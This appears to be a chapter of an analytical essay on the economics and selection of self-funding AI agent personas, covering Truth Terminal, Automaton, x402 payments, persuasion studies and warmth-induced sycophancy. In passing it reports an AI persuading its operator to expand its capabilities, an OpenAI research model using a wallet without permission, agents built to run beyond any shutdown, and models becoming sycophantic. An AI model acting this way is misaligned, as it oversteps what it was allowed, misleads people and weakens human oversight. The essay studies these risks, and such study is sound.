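The share of the surplus that the developer takes greatly affects how fast a line of agents can grow. Suppose each agent has $168 a week left after its running costs, and a copy costs $672 to start. An agent that keeps the whole surplus can pay for a copy in four weeks. If every copy did equally well, one agent would become 64 after 24 weeks. If the developer took half of the surplus, each copy would take eight weeks to fund, and there would be only eight agents after the same period. Audiences probably wouldn't support 64 copies of the same comedian persona, but even a much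 smaller advantage would add up over time.

In the long run, then, selection would favour agents that keep their own money. But developers have to create them first, and Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear earlier because they pay the developer. An untaxed agent needs a developer willing to give the income away, perhaps as an experiment.

Much of the money in this market does not reach the operators or the agents. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on a study of more than 1,900 AI-agent projects with tokens. Token holders lost $191.7 million in total, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents were trading autonomously. These projects promised trading rather than entertainment, but the result is also a warning for fans who buy a persona's token.

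### A loyal operator

A persona may not need to control money or computers itself if someone who controls them is devoted to it. Ayrey asks Truth Terminal what it wants and works to carry out its stated wishes. He told Walker that when GOAT appeared, he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the token. He looked through the possible answers, found that practically all were endorsements, and approved the post.

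In an October 2024 post quoted by IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote that a misaligned language model had used humour and charisma to persuade a human (Ayrey himself) to "bootstrap its capabilities" by giving it an X account and building tools for it. He also thought the audience's reactions were putting evolutionary pressure on the persona's character.

The arrangement gives a persona many of the benefits of independence without requiring it to plan, because Ayrey and his colleagues can sign contracts, sell tokens at a sensible moment and buy hardware. If personas get computing power mainly through such help, the trait that matters most is the ability to win over one competent person and keep him interested. A good programmer who works on a persona at weekends may help it more than 100,000 followers who enjoy its jokes.

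But a loyal operator has to decide what the persona wants. Truth Terminal gave different people different answers about how it would use Andreessen's grant, and a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. Asking several times reduces the effect of chance, but Ayrey still chose the questions. He also trained the model on his own conversations, so some of the wishes he carries out may be versions of his own.

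A human helper can also lose interest, lose the keys or die. Hu and Fangting imagine this happening to the owner of an agent on a blockchain network that nobody can shut down. Nobody would notice or correct changes in the agent's behaviour. It would keep running until it ran out of money, and anybody could revive it years later by adding some to its wallet. An admirer could therefore revive a persona years after its operator died.

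No well-known persona is in that position yet. If Ayrey disappeared, Truth Terminal would probably stop posting, because nobody would approve its posts, and its wallet might remain untouched for years. One practical reason for the Truth Collective is that an organisation can appoint someone to replace him.

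## Earning by paid work compared with earning by attention

An agent with enough paying customers would need neither fans nor a devoted operator like Ayrey. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, free software for agents meant to support themselves this way. Each agent pays for its own computing and stops when its money runs out.

### How Automaton works

When somebody starts an Automaton, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and opens an account for the agent on Conway Cloud, a hosting service from Wen's project, Conway Research. The agent follows a "genesis prompt", its creator's first instructions. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent can rent servers, register domain names and call leading models without a human setting up the accounts. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. It also writes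 its own SOUL.md and can edit most of its code, though its creator can inspect every change.

The agent's balance determines how much computing it can use:

| Tier | What happens |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses a leading model and wakes up often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, wakes up less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | It makes as few model calls as possible while it looks for any source of income |
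| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

The tiers make a small balance last longer, but they create a kind of poverty trap. An agent that is running out of money has a worse model and fewer attempts for finding customers than it had when it was rich.

A successful agent can start a child on a new server, fund its wallet and write its genesis prompt. Parent and child both have three rules that they cannot edit. The first forbids harming people, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. The second requires the agent to earn its existence, and describes "honest work that others voluntarily pay for" as the only legitimate way to survive. The third forbids deception. A creator can also use a command to add money to an agent's balance, so a creator who is fond of an unprofitable agent can keep it running.

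### What the agents earned

Nancy's *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (2026) reports that Wen's announcement had nearly 6 million views and that more than 18,000 agents registered within days. Wen was paying for a good deal of their computing, so the first large population of agents designed to support themselves by work depended partly on patronage. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, describes him loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

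Wen was vague about which agents were making money. He said an agent with a profitable strategy, for example on a prediction market, would not advertise it, as a human trader wouldn't. That is reasonable, but he could have said the same if hardly any agents were earning. He expected returns to resemble those of startups, where most attempts fail and a few grow very large.

In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd reports running an agent for 14 days. It completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model calls and earned nothing. vmxd does not name the software but quotes Automaton's slogan almost word for word. The goals had names like "Create live proposal batch #265". The agent wrote proposals nobody had requested and compiled lists of possible customers.

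vmxd praises the engineering but thinks its makers solved the easy half of the problem. Spending money takes a wallet and some code, while earning it takes customers, a reputation and a product. vmxd goes too far in suggesting that a language model without customers can only produce busywork, since Felix found buyers for its guides. A single run also says little about 18,000 agents with different instructions. But Automaton's tiers apply financial pressure without giving an agent any help in finding a customer, and this agent responded by producing more sales material.

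Fortune Cat, another agent on Conway Cloud, had $7.61 left after more than 230 hours. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, published under the byline Tiphis, it lists writing technical articles for tips as its main source of income. Tips are attention income, and this article is about the agent's own struggle to stay alive. The agent ends by asking readers to send money to its wallet but doesn't say how much earlier readers had sent.

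Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, none of which was still running. Each was started for a task of a few hours at most, so the number does not show that Fortune Cat was successful.

The clearest financial success connected with Automaton was CONWAY, a memecoin launched by members of the crypto community. It was supposed to pass part of its trading fees to Wen. Nancy reports that its market value briefly exceeded $11 million, then fell heavily. Traders were excited about agents that could earn a living, whether or not any agents were doing so.

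### Buterin's criticism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, responded to Wen on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his main complaint, that Wen was "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning that people would take longer to notice and correct what an AI was doing wrong. He wrote that for now the result is "slop" that solves no useful problem and isn't even good entertainment. Once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, he argued, lengthening that distance would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity.

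He also objected to calling such agents sovereign when they depend on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026), he sees this dependence as a hidden form of trust, because the companies could withdraw or change the models at any time. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes his view that "the point of ethereum is to set us free", where "us" means humans.

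The point about dependence is correct. Most of the models that Conway Research lists belong to large American companies, and the agents depended on Wen's ability to pay for more servers.

The argument about feedback is less clear-cut. If an agent really had to live on voluntary payments, its customers would give it feedback with every purchase, and it couldn't ignore them for as long as an agent with independent funding could. But customers can only judge what they see. Someone who buys a working program may not know that the agent copied it from somebody else, and an agent living on Wen's server credits didn't have to satisfy any customers.

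In an interview published the same day, Wen argued that it is safer to build such agents in public, where people can watch how they develop, than in private. He was not answering Buterin directly. Publishing the code lets outsiders inspect it, but they may still not know what thousands of running agents are doing.

Others defended the experiment. Nancy quotes Nader Dabit, formerly of the crypto company Eigen Labs, who thought the industry needed more crazy ideas even if this one failed. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, thought telling people what not to build was futile and preferred to shape the platforms such agents run on. Denis Romanovskiy, an executive at the software company Softswiss, raised a more practical doubt, saying that models were not yet reliable enough at planning, remembering and using tools to earn money without supervision.

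### Doing a job and getting paid for it

Models have become much better at paid work since October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index. The index tests agents on real freelance projects, and an agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The 2.5% success rate that Qu and colleagues treat as an obstacle dates from the index's introduction. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the obstacle is now much smaller.

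Qu and colleagues illustrate their idea with an agent that receives $5 for a job such as designing a poster and spends 75 cents on running costs. Suppose the client pays only if the poster is as good as a professional's, but the agent spends the 75 cents either way. The agent then breaks even at a success rate of 15%. At 2.5%, it earns an average of 12.5 cents a job and loses about 62 cents. At 41.3%, it earns about $2.07 a job, for a profit of about $1.32.

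The index's projects are not $5 posters, and they may cost much more than 75 cents to attempt. The example also assumes that the agent finds clients without effort. If it has to send out pitches at 14 cents each, the average cost of a goal in the 14-day run, it needs to win at least one client for every nine pitches. The agent in that run worked through 276 goals without earning anything.

Even good work for a real buyer may go unpaid. *I'm an AI with $25 and a mission*, from Elif's Newsletter, describes an agent that tried to earn bounties, rewards that software projects offer for specific improvements. It valued its careful, tested work at $800. But the project apparently shut down its bounty programme because so many AI agents were submitting poor code, and it closed the agent's good submission along with the rest. The agent concluded that project maintainers could not tell one AI agent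 from another. It had also tried investing, but a 7.8% return on its $18 would have earned about $1.40 a year.

A shop has the advantage that customers already know where it is. Andon Labs, which tests the abilities of AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. It then worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. After the first phase, Anthropic said it would not hire Claude for the job. The Claude model in that phase was older than the models that now do well on the Remote Labor Index. Still, running a shop means setting prices and buying stock week after week, and a model that can finish a single project well may not be good at this.

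In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) removed the problem of finding customers. They put groups of six agents in simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each model call. An agent that ran out of energy was eliminated. Every day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program automatically checked the answers and rewarded correct ones.

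In the twelve worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. At the stated prices, their running costs came to about 3,800 units, so their earnings covered only about a quarter of this. Enough paid work was available, since the three daily puzzles were worth 70 units and six agents cost about 29 units a day to run. But the average payment was just over 15 units, so almost all the puzzles they solved were the easiest ones. Zhang and Shang chose the prices, so this does not predict what agents would earn in a real market, but it does show that guaranteed customers do not help an agent that cannot do most of the jobs.

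The agents also gave one another energy. Of 34 gifts to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 gave the recipient enough. In a separate world with no paid work, agents could also make gifts, but none did.

### What machine payments show

If many agents were supporting themselves through paid work, some of the money should be visible in the payment systems built for them. The most widely used is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It uses the web status code "402 Payment Required", which had gone unused for more than twenty years. When a program requests something from a website, such as a search result, the site replies with code 402 and a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed payment. A third party checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the site delivers what the program bought.

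x402 has handled a huge number of payments. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, counted more than 138 million on the Base blockchain alone, as reported by Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. Most were tiny. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives Chainalysis's finding that 87% were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

Payments above $1 made up 95% of the total value, according to an earlier Chainalysis analysis that Roy describes in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. The number of smaller payments can therefore rise by millions with little effect on the total.

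It is also hard to know how many of the buyers are AI agents, because an ordinary script that makes the same purchase every hour leaves the same kind of record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs tried to narrow this down. Hodge started with all the x402 payments the company could identify on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers.

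He then applied two tests to what remained. The permissive test counted buyers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, as if they were trying different services. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months and that the buyer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

| What the figure includes | Total since May 2025 |
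|---|---|
| All identified x402 payments | $52.7 million |
| Likely purchases | $25.62 million |
| Likely purchases by agents, permissive test | about $1.9 million |
| Likely purchases by agents, strict test | about $150,000 |

Hodge estimates that agents spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month on x402 in 2026. Neuro-sama probably brings in about $19,000 from subscriptions in a quiet month, so one popular entertainer may receive more than all those agents spend. But the tests may miss many agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that repeatedly buys the same service at a fixed price would look like a script. The figures also leave out card payments from customers to an agent's operator.

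These payments are mostly evidence about spending. FintecDaily reports that the largest category on Base was model inference, which is one of the main things an agent needs to keep running. So x402 shows that software can buy its own computing, the second link in the chain from attention to copies, but not that the software earned the money first. Hodge also found that much of the trade in late 2025 looked like people creating memecoins rather than buying useful services.

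Adding up dollars across blockchains can be even more misleading. Bitquery examined a broader set of payments that use the same kind of signed authorisation, worth $2.59 billion in August 2026. The Arbitrum blockchain accounted for 90% of the money but 1.9% of the payments. Most of that money was passing through a bridge, a service that moves funds between blockchains, and was unrelated to purchases by agents.

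An agent selling its services at these prices would have to make 1,680 sales a week at ten cents each, or 16,800 at one cent, to cover the $168 weekly cost of running a cheap model nonstop. An automated service that other programs call constantly could make that many sales, but it would not need a personality.

### How the two routes compare

| | Paid work | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Size of market | Very large, though agents can reach only part of it | Smaller, but one character can reach millions of people |
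| Variation in income | Low with many small jobs, high when selling new products | High |
| Competition | People, companies and other agents offering the same work | Other entertainment, though fans may not accept a substitute |
| Identity | Clients and job sites often want a legal name | A social media account and a wallet may be enough |
| Reputation | Helps to win clients, who mainly want the result | Much of what people are paying for |
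| Traits rewarded | Accuracy, low cost and skill at finding clients | Novelty, a recognisable character and, with some audiences, intimacy |

The market for work is larger than the market for entertainment, which is the main reason to expect AI workers to outgrow AI entertainers. But an agent cannot earn from jobs it never hears about or that clients will not give to a machine. For now, most of the benefit of better models probably goes to companies and freelancers who already have clients.

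Paid work can provide a steadier income. Suppose the agent in the poster example gets 100 jobs a week and succeeds at 41.3% of them. It earns about $206 a week on average, and between roughly $157 and $256 in 95% of weeks. An entertainer with a one-in-ten chance each week of a $2,000 hit earns nearly the same on average, but needs much larger savings to last until the next hit.

This steadiness depends on the jobs being independent. If they all come through one website and the website bans the agent, the agent immediately loses all its income. The closure of the bounty programme had much the same effect. An entertainer can lose its account too, but its fans may look for it elsewhere.

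Anonymity is more of a problem for agents when they sell than when they buy. With x402, an agent can buy a service without an account or a name. A client hiring an agent may want to know who will fix the work or return the money if something goes wrong. An admirer who sends a small gift has less reason to ask, because the agent has already amused her. People can declare in a register that they own an agent, but Hodge notes that most have not and that nobody verifies the claims.

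The bounty programme also shows why reputation matters to a worker. If buyers cannot tell careful agents from careless ones, the careful ones spend more on each job and earn no more for it. Selection would then favour cheap, mediocre agents that apply for everything. Once buyers can see an agent's record, accurate work earns more. Entertainers have less of this problem because people can usually tell whether a joke is funny before they pay.

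Theft and fraud are a third route. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model checked 362 wallet addresses and used one of them without permission to pay its fees on a test network.

### When fame brings in customers

Many agents that sell something also depend on attention. Operation Talon's *Day 9* is a progress report from an operator whose agents had made 21 products and written 100,000 words of content, but had earned only $29 in nine days. The operator blamed the shop's lack of visitors, not the products. A similar experiment whose owner documented it in public was said to have reached $8,400 a month within 13 days. The $8,400 figure is hearsay and the products may have been better, but Felix also sold far more after Eliason talked about it on a podcast.

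One way to classify such income is to ask whether the customer would have bought the same thing from an unknown seller. One customer found and bought an Operation Talon product that the operator had never promoted, which was almost certainly service income. Someone who buys a guide from Felix because it is the famous AI running its own company is paying partly for the character. The guide may still be useful, in which case Felix's fame served as advertising.

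A charming persona may have an advantage in getting paid work. Felix's audience brought it customers that an equally skilled but unknown agent would have had to find by sending thousands of pitches. The advantage should be greatest when many agents can do the work and buyers have no other way to choose between them. It should shrink if buyers come to use reliable ratings, or if other programs do the buying without being exposed to the persona.

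Sometimes an agent's paid work also attracts an audience. People read Fortune Cat's articles partly to find out whether it will survive, and someone might buy a drink from a shop run by Claude just to see what happens. A failure can then attract as much interest as a success. An agent that loses money in amusing ways might receive more in tips than a competent one earns in wages, and its audience would have little reason to want it to improve.

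## Whether selection for charm also selects for planning and competence

Competence could spread among personas even if nobody pays for it, as long as the personas people like most are also the better planners. Biologists call this a correlated response, in which one trait changes because organisms inherit it with another that selection favours.

### How selection on one trait changes another

*Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out the formula that plant and animal breeders use for a single trait, in which the trait's average changes by h²S each generation. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variation that offspring can inherit. If people copy only personas that score 10 points above average for charm, and the heritability is 60%, the next generation should average 6 points higher than the last.

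The biologist Russell Lande extended the formula to several traits at once, and he and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure the selection on each. The equation is:

Δz = Gβ

- Δz lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation.
- G is a matrix, or table, of inherited variation. It contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two traits go together.
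- β lists the selection gradients. A trait's gradient is the increase in relative fitness for each extra unit of that trait when the other traits stay the same.

Take two traits, charm and agency, where agency means skill at planning and carrying out tasks without help. Measure each on a scale that gives it an inherited variance of 1. Their covariance is then the same as their correlation, r, which lies between −1 and 1. A persona one unit above average in charm leaves 50% more copies than average, so the gradient for charm is 0.5. Nobody cares about agency, so its gradient is 0. The equation gives:

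Δcharm = (1 × 0.5) + (r × 0) = 0.5

Δagency = (r × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 0.5r

If r is 0.4, agency rises by 0.2 in each generation, although no patron has paid for it. If r is negative, agency falls.

Patrons and platforms may also punish independence. A website might ban accounts that act without a human, or an operator might shut down a persona that spends money without asking. If the gradient for agency is −0.2, the change in agency becomes 0.5r − 0.2.

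| r | Change in agency, if only charm matters | Change in agency, if independence costs 0.2 | Change in charm, if independence costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.34 |

Agency now rises only when r is above 0.4. The punishment also slows the growth of charm when r is positive, because some of the personas platforms remove are charming.

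A trait sometimes evolves in the opposite direction to the selection acting on it. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, applied the equation to *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnips. In one experiment, bumblebees chose which plants to pollinate over nine generations. Three scent compounds became more abundant although selection acted against each of them, because the plants inherited them along with traits that selection favoured. The equation was less successful when breeders selected for short plants. It predicted smaller petals, but the petals became larger.

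### What is different about text files

The equation comes from a theory about genes. Its standard form assumes that many genes contribute to each trait and that the trait follows a bell curve, according to *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*. Even the single-trait formula relies heavily on a bell curve among the parents' genotypes (Houchmandzadeh 2013, *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*). Persona files may not fit these assumptions. One added line can turn a cautious persona into a reckless one, and if most personas come from two popular templates, their traits will form two clumps.

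G can also change during selection. In the plants that Zu and colleagues studied, three generations of breeding for height reduced the inherited variance in height from about 23 square centimetres to 2.8. An operator can change the G of a group of personas overnight by moving them to a new model.

*Personality Self-Replicators* notes that such agents, like memes, can split and combine freely and still work. Somebody who likes one persona's jokes can paste them into another persona's file and leave the first one's budgeting rules behind. The correlation between humor and good budgeting would then disappear, even without selection against either. Copying a whole folder instead preserves accidental combinations. If the funniest persona happens to have good budgeting rules, every full copy will have them too.

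So the equation cannot forecast how personas will change, even if selection does act on them. It is useful because it separates two easily confused questions: whether anything rewards or punishes agency directly, and whether charm and agency are correlated.

### Persuasion and general ability

Nobody seems to have measured r directly among personas. To do so, researchers could run many persona files on the same model, let an audience decide which ones to tip, and test them all on planning. Studies of persuasion are a partial substitute. They have large samples, but changing somebody's mind about a policy is different from getting them to tip.

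*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds on one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, opinions moved about 1.6 percentage points further for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Models trained with more computing power are usually more capable, so this suggests a positive correlation (r) between persuasiveness and capability.

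Differences in training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, it chose the best of at least 12 drafts. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 GPT-4o. Llama's own abilities had not changed. A more capable model was choosing its replies, much as Ayrey did for Truth Terminal.

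The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Choosing among drafts reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 points, and the newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older one's. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the conversations with the most claims tended to contain more errors. But telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of trying to say a lot. El and Zou may have seen something similar when training for audience approval led to invented numbers.

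The evidence from newer models is mixed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. An earlier study with an older Claude model had found no such advantage, so Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better general ability.

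The ranking of the models fits this explanation less well. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by about 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12, though the margins of error overlap. Grok 4 came last even though it had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That was about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3. In the first experiment, Grok 4 had done about as well as the older GPT-4.1.

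Chen and colleagues also looked at which tactics were associated with large changes of opinion. Asking people to do something, such as calling their representative, had the strongest association. Citing sources and numbers had almost none, which conflicts with the earlier British results. This contrast between tactics matters for r because a persona needs broad knowledge to argue from evidence but very little to ask for a favour. These are only associations, and a chatbot may ask more of people it is already persuading.

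*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at changing people's opinions on nine controversial topics. The more persuasive models also tended to get more positive reactions, while weaker ones often hardened people's existing views. So r for persuasion is probably positive across models. But the draft-picking experiment shows that an operator can make a model much more persuasive without making it more capable.

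### Warmth and accuracy

Many patrons pay for something closer to warmth than to political persuasion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

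The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often, on average, to questions about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The gap was about 12 points when users said they were sad and 11 when users stated a false belief. But the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Most of the models apparently kept their knowledge but became less likely to use it when talking to people.

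To check that the warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained their three largest models on the same conversations in a cold style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion weights, on two versions of 15,870 conversations from the same source, one with the original replies and one with warm replies. Each cell in the table gives the change in score, in points, first for the original replies and then for the warm ones.

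| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| Resisting common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

In nine of the twelve comparisons, the original replies did at least as badly as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to training on long, chatty conversations unlike the test questions. When they used training examples closer to the tests, warmth lowered scores in mathematics and trivia little or not at all. But scores for honesty under pressure still fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. These scores measure whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when it has a reason to.

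Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Small models seem to lose abilities after almost any fine-tuning of this kind, so warmth makes little further difference. Larger models can keep their abilities and still become less willing to contradict people.

Neither study suggests that warmth generally makes a model more competent. An operator can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by asking for warmth only where it is useful. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its best trivia score and lost at most about a point in mathematics. This suggests that r depends partly on how the operator words the prompt.

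### What wins votes

LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The two were variants of the same model, so the manner of their answers probably accounted for much of the difference.

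*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes research in which people often gave higher ratings to answers that matched their own views, so training a model for good ratings could make it less truthful. It also covers a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did.

Votes on LMArena still have some connection with ability. The only model ranked above Maverick in April 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also among the best on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Many visitors to LMArena ask for help and can tell when an answer is no use. Patrons of an entertainer have less to check, so their choices should favour competence less than these votes do. GPT-4o's admirers wanted to keep it even though OpenAI offered them a more capable replacement.

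### Why a lasting audience might require competence

A model can win a vote with one good answer, but a persona funded by subscriptions has to stay interesting for months. It needs to remember its regulars, return to old jokes without wearing them out, and notice when people are getting bored. An agent running a small business needs similar skills. Jones and Bergen's 2024 review lists several abilities that could make a model more persuasive over repeated conversations, including understanding what people think, asking questions to learn about them, storing the answers, and withholding information until it will have the most effect. If these abilities keep subscribers paying, r should be higher for subscription personas than for those that depend on a brief craze for a token.

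*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion needs this kind of planning. A persuader had to talk a target into choosing a particular one of three policy proposals. The target cared about only some of the proposals' effects and was missing some of the facts. Revealing two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would lead it to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore had to find out what the target knew and wanted before deciding what to tell it.

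The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 65% of games when it could see the program's information and preferences, but in only 6% when it had to ask about them. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% and 29%, respectively. In the second version, the humans asked more questions and revealed about half as many facts as o3 did.

When people played the target, o3 succeeded in 51% of games without being shown what they knew and wanted, compared with 34% for human persuaders. It could persuade people without the careful questioning that the program required, perhaps because they volunteered useful information or responded to good rhetoric. The researchers excluded many games because the person playing the target had misunderstood the role, which left 43 games for o3 in this condition.

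o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models might well do better against the program. That would not change the main point, which is that a persuader could win people over without much planning. The British experiments point the same way, since giving models personal information about their listeners added only about 0.4 percentage points to their effect. But all these conversations were short. They don't show whether a persona could hold someone's interest for six months without a good memory and some understanding of that person.

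Money could link charm to competence even if nothing else does. A persona with many admirers can afford a better model, and its copies will also be more capable if they keep the same model setting. Running a top model nonstop to operate a computer costs about $2,400 a week, which only a popular persona could pay.

The money a persona earns through charm makes it more competent only if the operator chooses to spend it on a better model. An operator who cares mainly about income might do better to improve the persona's manner. In the British experiments, a model with ten times as much training computation gained about 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while choosing among a small Llama model's drafts added about 3. Entertainment may be different, since a weak model may be unable to write good jokes. Even so, a better model stops being worth its price once the audience can't tell the difference.

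### When patrons do the planning

Dogs have benefited greatly from human affection, and one reason may be that they let people solve problems for them. Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2003), in *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, taught dogs and hand-raised wolves to get meat by opening a bin or pulling a rope, then made the task impossible. The dogs looked at the nearby human sooner and for longer than the wolves did. Humans had raised the wolves too, so early contact with people is unlikely to explain the difference.

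The dogs were not necessarily less intelligent, since turning to a human is a good strategy when the human can open the bin. But an animal that can rely on help gains less from being able to manage alone.

Patrons could have the same effect on personas. Suppose that, without help, bad planning would shut down 30% of careless personas in a year but only 10% of careful ones. If admirers rescue nine out of ten personas that get into trouble, those rates fall to 3% and 1%. Careful planning then raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points instead of 20, so selection for it is much weaker.

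Getting into trouble may even help a persona attract patrons. Some of Evil Neuro's viewers became committed fans because they felt sorry for it. A persona that announces it has three days of server time left gives its followers a reason to donate and tell their friends, which a persona that quietly renews its own server contract does not. If that happened often, patronage would reward poor planning and select against agency, even if nobody objected to personas being independent.

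Rescues take time and money, however, and followers can tire of them. Ten programmers may be happy to look after ten favourite personas, but they cannot look after a thousand copies. As copies multiply, more will have to manage without help, and careful planning will become more valuable again. Patrons' help therefore weakens selection for competence most while personas are few and famous, as they are now.

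People have also bred animals for skill. Shepherds kept the dogs that could herd sheep, however affectionate the others were. If patrons acted more like employers, paying a persona to achieve something difficult and stopping when it failed, they would select for competence directly, and r would matter less.

### Most ability comes from the underlying model

Personas can become much more competent without any selection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Chen and colleagues note that the figure for the best model in November 2025 was almost five hours. A year later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks. Success on the Remote Labor Index has also risen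 steeply. A persona whose operator kept its model up to date would have gained much of this improvement even if its files had never changed.

Selection for charm raises agency much less among personas on the same model, because they share most of their abilities. If charm has a standard deviation of 1, agency has one of 0.2, and the correlation r between them is 0.4, their covariance is 0.4 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.08. With a selection gradient of 0.5 for charm, agency then rises by 0.04 in each generation. If a new model raises every persona's agency by 2 on the same scale, selection would need 50 generations to match that upgrade.

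These numbers are invented, and persona files do contribute something to competence. Notes about which hosting company is cheapest, or a rule to check the balance before spending, can make an agent more effective without changing its model.

Personas spread across several models would vary more in agency than personas on a single model, so selection could change their average agency faster. People's taste would then help decide which models the personas ran on. If admirers preferred a charming older model, as GPT-4o's admirers did, the average persona could become less capable than if operators had chosen models by test scores.

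In either case, an AI performer whose fans still pay only for its jokes may be able to handle its own accounts in 2027 because its model has improved.

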